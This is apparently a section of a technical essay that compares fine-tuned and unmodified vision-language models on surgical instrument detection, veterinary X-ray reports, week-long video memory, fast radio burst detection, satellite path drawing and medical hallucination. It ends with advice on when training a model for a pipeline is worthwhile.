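If tests show that a pipeline makes too many errors, the builder can improve the software around the model or train a model for the task. Studies that compare models trained for a task with unmodified models rarely test both under the same conditions. One system may have extra tools or more of the original data, and the unmodified model is often much weaker than the best one available today.

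### Surgical instruments and animal X-rays

Fine-tuning tends to help when the images look little like ordinary photographs. Poudel, Simon and Linte (2026), in *Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*, tested three VLMs on finding seven types of instrument in videos of robot-assisted prostate surgery. They fine-tuned the models on 2,324 labeled frames from eight operations and tested them on 1,125 frames from five others, containing 2,861 instruments. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. They also fine-tuned Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts names as text, on the same frames.

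| Errors | Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Grounding DINO, unmodified | Grounding DINO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument missed | 1,170 | 329 | 1,365 | 351 |
| Right place, wrong name | 1,313 | 249 | 1,516 | 299 |
| Right name, poor location | 229 | 140 | 171 | 56 |
| Wrong name and poor location | 471 | 81 | 673 | 17 |
| Nothing there | 337 | 133 | 272 | 49 |
| Duplicate report | 0 | 0 | 2 | 79 |

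Training cut the share of instruments that Qwen missed from 40.9% to 11.5%. A verifier that checked only Qwen's reports could not have recovered any of the 1,170 missed instruments.

The other two VLMs improved less. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 reported all seven instruments in every frame. Afterwards it usually named instruments correctly, but 1,468 of the correctly named ones had poorly placed boxes. The VLMs had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the test doesn't show whether a leading 2026 model would need the training.

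Elsner, McNally and colleagues (2026), in *V-REX*, trained a small VLM on 15 million image-text pairs to write reports on veterinary X-rays. They compared the findings in its reports with those in veterinarians' reports. The largest version, with 925 million parameters, had an F1 score of 0.40, while OpenAI's unmodified o3 scored 0.20. But o3 dates from 2025, and the researchers tested no newer general-purpose model. They also used o3 to extract the findings for scoring.

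The type of training mattered as much as the decision to train. PaliGemma, a general-purpose VLM with three billion parameters, scored 0.38 when the researchers fine-tuned all its weights, but only 0.13 with LoRA. Elsner and colleagues conclude that training a specialist from scratch works better than fine-tuning. Their evidence is thin. The largest V-REX scored only 0.02 higher than the fully fine-tuned PaliGemma and took 600 days of computing on one H100 chip, compared with five days for PaliGemma. V-REX also used an image encoder already trained on veterinary data.

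### A trained controller for a week of video

*EgoWitness* (Fang, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether models could remember particular objects and rooms across a week of recordings from cameras worn by six people in a shared house. A typical question asks who last saw a certain bottle of detergent. The main test has 1,320 multiple-choice questions, and guessing would get 26.5% of them right.

EgoClue uses a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, as its controller. The controller chooses which tool to call, reads the result as text, and either calls another tool or answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash inspects images and video, GPT-5.3 Chat searches text summaries, and ordinary code calculates routes and durations. The researchers trained only the controller, first on 1,100 example dialogues and then with reinforcement learning on 4,650 other questions.

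| Model that gives the answer | Input | Shared house | Other places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, unmodified | Tools | 23.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after example dialogues | Tools | 58.6% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after both steps | Tools | 72.7% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | Tools | 65.8% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tools | 46.1% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 32 frames | 73.6% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Up to 32 frames | 70.0% | 80.8% |
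| GPT-6.1 Sol | Up to 32 frames | 58.8% | 67.6% |

The first three rows are a fair comparison, because only the controller's training differs. But the unmodified controller was an unusually weak starting point, because only 25.8% of its runs followed the required format and runs without a usable answer counted as wrong. Enforcing a schema might have recovered some of these runs, but it probably would not have closed the gap. A controller trained by reinforcement learning alone followed the format 99.2% of the time and still scored 40.7%.

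The comparison with the models in the last three rows is uneven because they had no tools and could not ask for another view. For questions about who last saw an object, the available recordings typically spanned 112 hours, and the evenly spaced frames never came within five minutes of the last sighting. No model that worked directly from frames scored above 35% on these questions, and the trained controller scored 38.3%.

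With the same tools, the trained controller beat the best prompted one, GPT-5.3 Chat, by 6.9 points. Gemini 4 Argon did much worse with the tools than with frames alone, possibly because, as a controller, it received another model's text descriptions instead of the images. A pipeline can therefore make a strong model perform much worse, so it makes sense to test the model alone before concluding that it needs training.

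In places the training hadn't covered, Gemini with frames alone scored 7.9 points higher than the trained system. This doesn't necessarily mean that the training transferred badly, because those recordings were much shorter and 32 frames covered them better. On the main test, the trained system had lower fees for outside models, at $67 compared with $110 for Gemini with frames alone. The $67 leaves out the cost of running the small controller, and neither figure includes training.

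### Radio bursts in simulated and real data

A fast radio burst is a flash of radio waves that lasts a few milliseconds and usually comes from outside our galaxy. Its lower frequencies arrive later, so it appears as a curved streak on a plot of frequency against time. *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection* (Santos, Queiroz and colleagues, 2026) compares two small unmodified VLMs, which were given such plots, with SwinYNet, a detector trained to find these bursts.

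On 2,000 simulated recordings, half of them with a burst, the VLM Gemma 4 E2B classified 94.1% correctly and SwinYNet 92.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemma missed 95 of the 1,000 bursts, most of them faint. It misclassified 4.8% of the interference samples as bursts, compared with 24.6% for SwinYNet. But SwinYNet gave every burst a higher score than every sample without one, so a different threshold would have removed all its errors.

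The general-purpose model did far worse on real telescope data, with 600 known bursts and 1,000 recordings without one:

| System | Bursts found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 171 (28.5%) | 2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 162 (27.0%) | 5 |
| SwinYNet, published result | 574 (95.7%) | 0 |

The simulated bursts were about 30 times as prominent as the real ones. Gemma 4 E2B found 84% of the real bursts that stood out clearly in the picture, but only one of the 77 faintest. A quarter of the real bursts left no more trace in the picture than random noise can produce.

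SwinYNet reads the full recording at its original resolution, while Gemma received a reduced picture of two seconds of it, so the comparison is between two complete systems rather than two models. Training Gemma on the same pictures could not have recovered a signal they didn't contain, so the builder would first have to change the input to find the faint bursts.

### Training that made a model worse

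In *RemoteVLPG*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter VLM to draw a described path on a satellite image. They built three versions. One writes the coordinates as text, one has an added decoder that outputs all the points at once, and one starts from random points and gradually corrects them. They first trained all three on a large general dataset that included about 90,000 path-related examples, then fine-tuned each on a small set from the same source as the test images, with 1,024 paths for LPBench and 744 for PPBench, which shows Paris.

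The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true paths as a percentage of the image's diagonal, so lower is better. The last column gives the results of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had no training for the task.

| Test and version | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the small set | Fine-tuned with general examples mixed in | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPBench, text | 6.33 | 2.42 | 2.10 | 1.10 |
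| LPBench, decoder | 2.24 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| LPBench, gradual correction | 2.63 | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.10 |
| PPBench, text | 2.61 | 4.84 | 3.47 | 2.85 |
| PPBench, decoder | 2.26 | 2.45 | 2.23 | 2.85 |
| PPBench, gradual correction | 2.30 | 2.18 | 2.11 | 2.85 |

Fine-tuning helped every version on LPBench, but on PPBench it nearly doubled the text version's error and reduced the share of its answers in a valid format from 97.8% to 81.3%. Dang and colleagues suggest that the Paris images, with their wide roads and regular buildings, were too uniform and narrowed what the model had learned. The text version is affected most because each coordinate depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake carries into the rest of the path.

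Mixing in general examples recovered part of the loss. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a balanced mixture of general and specialized examples lets a model learn to tell similar categories apart without losing its general skills. A builder who fine-tunes a model for one question should therefore retest it on every other question the pipeline uses it for.

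The trained models' advantage also depended on where the images came from. On 34 new images of Tokyo and Shenyang, Gemini's error was 2.02, compared with 2.56 for the best trained version. These figures, like those in the table, are for instructions that give directions and approximate distances in the fixed wording used in fine-tuning. With longer descriptions of the scenery, the best trained version did better than all seven commercial models on LPBench and PPBench, but Gemini still did better on the new cities.

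### Medical training and hallucinations

Specialized training can make a model more likely to report things that aren't there. In *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), the median share of answers free of hallucinations was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for medical ones. The medical models scored slightly higher on a measure of general performance (88.7% against 85.2%), but that difference could be due to chance. The paper's explanation is that training on narrow clinical material strongly biases models toward expected findings.

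*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) reduces differences other than training by comparing general-purpose and medical models of equal size. It pairs LLaVA-1.5 with LLaVA-Med, and Qwen3-VL with MedGemma. The general-purpose model did better in both pairs on all five types of medical image. However, the second pair doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, because MedGemma is not a trained version of Qwen3-VL.

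In *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026), the medically trained model MedQwen hallucinated less and had higher recall than both general-purpose models and other medical ones. So medical training doesn't necessarily increase hallucinations, although knowledge of a field doesn't prevent them. Fine-tuning had similar limits outside medicine, where the fine-tuned model in *MissingBench-Verified* still overlooked most of the missing parts.

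A useful training set would include many cases where the expected finding is absent. For the kitchen camera, that means bare hobs, pans on unlit burners and reflections that look like flames. Without these cases, a model could score well by learning that the camera usually shows a pan.

### Will stronger general-purpose models make training unnecessary?

Some builders would rather work on good checks and wait for stronger general-purpose models than retrain their own. An unmodified Gemini model beat the trained systems on video from new places in *EgoWitness* and on satellite images of new cities, which supports this approach. The surgical and X-ray studies are weak evidence against this approach because neither tested a current leading model.

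The radio study is better evidence against it. The VLM rarely raised false alarms, so checking its reports could hardly have improved the result. The system's weakness was missing bursts, and a stronger model would have been given the same images.

Later stages can't repair errors of perception if they work only from the model's answer. If the answer omits an instrument, no rule can recover it from that answer alone, but a second detector with access to the image could still find it. An omission also doesn't prove that the problem is in the model's weights. In the radio study, much of the information was lost before it reached the model. In *EgoWitness*, training the controller raised accuracy by 49 points while the vision model stayed the same, so most of the original failures came from how the controller used its tools.

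Yu and colleagues tested more directly where such errors arise. They asked VLMs multiple-choice questions about images, and separately trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's vision encoder for the same kinds of image. The classifier had to choose among all the categories.

| Model and images | Model's own answers | Classifier on its visual features |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, aircraft seen from above | 60.3% | 94.8% |
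| Qwen3-VL, aircraft seen from above | 71.3% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA, skin conditions | 41.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary aircraft photographs | 94.8% | 62.1% |

In the first three rows, the encoder captured the differences, but the model could not match them to the right names. A small classifier can correct this error of interpretation without changing the VLM's weights, but the builder needs access to the visual features, which rules out most closed models.

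Fine-tuning helps most when the input contains the evidence a task needs but the model can't yet detect, locate or name what it shows. If the model can interpret that evidence, better checks and stronger models are enough. If the evidence is missing from the input, the builder has to change the input first.

### What predicts whether training will help

Fine-tuning can help more with specialized images, such as those of surgery or animal X-rays, because general-purpose models have seen far fewer of them than ordinary photographs. But it isn't always necessary for unfamiliar images. Radio plots look very unlike photographs, yet Gemma recognized most of the clear bursts from a written description of their shape. Unfamiliar images are a bigger problem when the difference between two categories is hard to describe in words.

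In the surgical test, Grounding DINO placed its boxes more accurately than any of the VLMs, both before and after training. A pipeline that only has to report whether the keys are on the table or beside the kettle gains little from this precision, but a robot arm that has to pick them up may depend on it. Specialized models are also better at telling very similar categories apart. On a set of aircraft photographs, Yu and colleagues report 95.4% for a model designed for such distinctions and 66.2% for VLMs fine-tuned to answer in words. On food photographs, the scores were closer, at 98.6% and 95.3%.

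The amount of labeled data needed for fine-tuning depends on how much the model can already do. A few thousand frames were enough to teach Qwen the names of seven instruments. V-REX's accuracy at predicting the next token of a report rose from 21.0% with 100,000 pairs to 32.7% with 500,000 and 39.4% with 15 million. Small sets failed to teach path drawing from scratch. When Dang and colleagues skipped the large first round of training, at most 16% of the text version's answers had a valid format.

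The training data needs variety as well as quantity, because frames from one operation, like those from one kitchen incident, are not independent examples. The test set needs to come from operations not used in training, as in the study by Poudel and colleagues, or the score will partly reflect memorization of the training videos.

Fine-tuning is better suited to tasks where the question and the relevant facts are stable. Santos and colleagues changed only the prompt to have their VLMs separate bursts, interference and noise instead of answering yes or no, whereas a trained detector would have needed retraining. Gemma 4 E4B was right on 86.0% of simulated samples and never mislabeled interference or noise as a burst. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) notes that clinical guidelines soon go out of date, so a model trained on old records may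 recommend treatments that no longer work.

A weak base model has more room to improve, which makes the gain from training look larger. EgoClue's controller gained 49 points from training, but its final score was about the same as that of an unmodified Gemini 4 Argon with 32 frames. Comparing a trained model with its earlier version shows whether training improved it. Judging whether training was necessary requires comparing it with the best unmodified model the budget allows, using the same test cases and each model's best input.

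### Mixed designs

A builder can also train one small part of the pipeline and leave the general-purpose model unchanged. Poudel and colleagues found that, after training, Grounding DINO was better than Qwen at locating surgical instruments but worse at naming them. A pipeline could therefore have a detector like Grounding DINO draw the boxes and a VLM name what is in each one, much as the robot system of Pätzold and colleagues does. Poudel and colleagues didn't test this combination, and it would still miss any instrument the detector missed.

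The radio results show that even two systems with different weaknesses don't always improve each other. Suppose a pipeline reports a burst only when SwinYNet and Gemma 4 E2B agree. From the counts that Santos and colleagues give for the simulated data:

- SwinYNet alone finds 1,000 of 1,000 bursts, with 143 false alarms.
- The two together find 905, with 22 false alarms.

Adjusting SwinYNet's threshold would have removed all 143 false alarms without losing a burst, so there was no need to give up bursts to avoid them, even if false alarms were a serious problem. On the real data, SwinYNet had no false alarms for Gemma to reject, and requiring the two models to agree would have cut the number of bursts found from 574 to at most 171.

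In EgoClue, a small trained controller directs the search and general-purpose models inspect the evidence. When Fang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write the final answer from the evidence the controller had collected, it corrected 75 wrong answers but changed 46 correct ones to wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 74.9%. Sol had scored only 58.8% from frames alone, so the search mattered more than the choice of model for the final answer.

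For the kitchen camera, flame detection is the best candidate for training. The camera and hob don't move, the question never changes, and a missed flame could cause a fire. A small classifier could check a fixed crop of the burner while the VLM kept looking for the keys, glasses and phone. The builder could label thousands of frames in an hour by turning the burner on and off, but the training set would also need frames from other days, with different pans and lighting. The builder would have to collect some of these again after moving the camera.

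The classifier should replace the VLM's answer about the flame only if it misses fewer flames than the VLM on days left out of training, without raising many more false alarms. Until then, the pipeline can run both and log every frame on which they disagree, since those frames are the most useful to label next.
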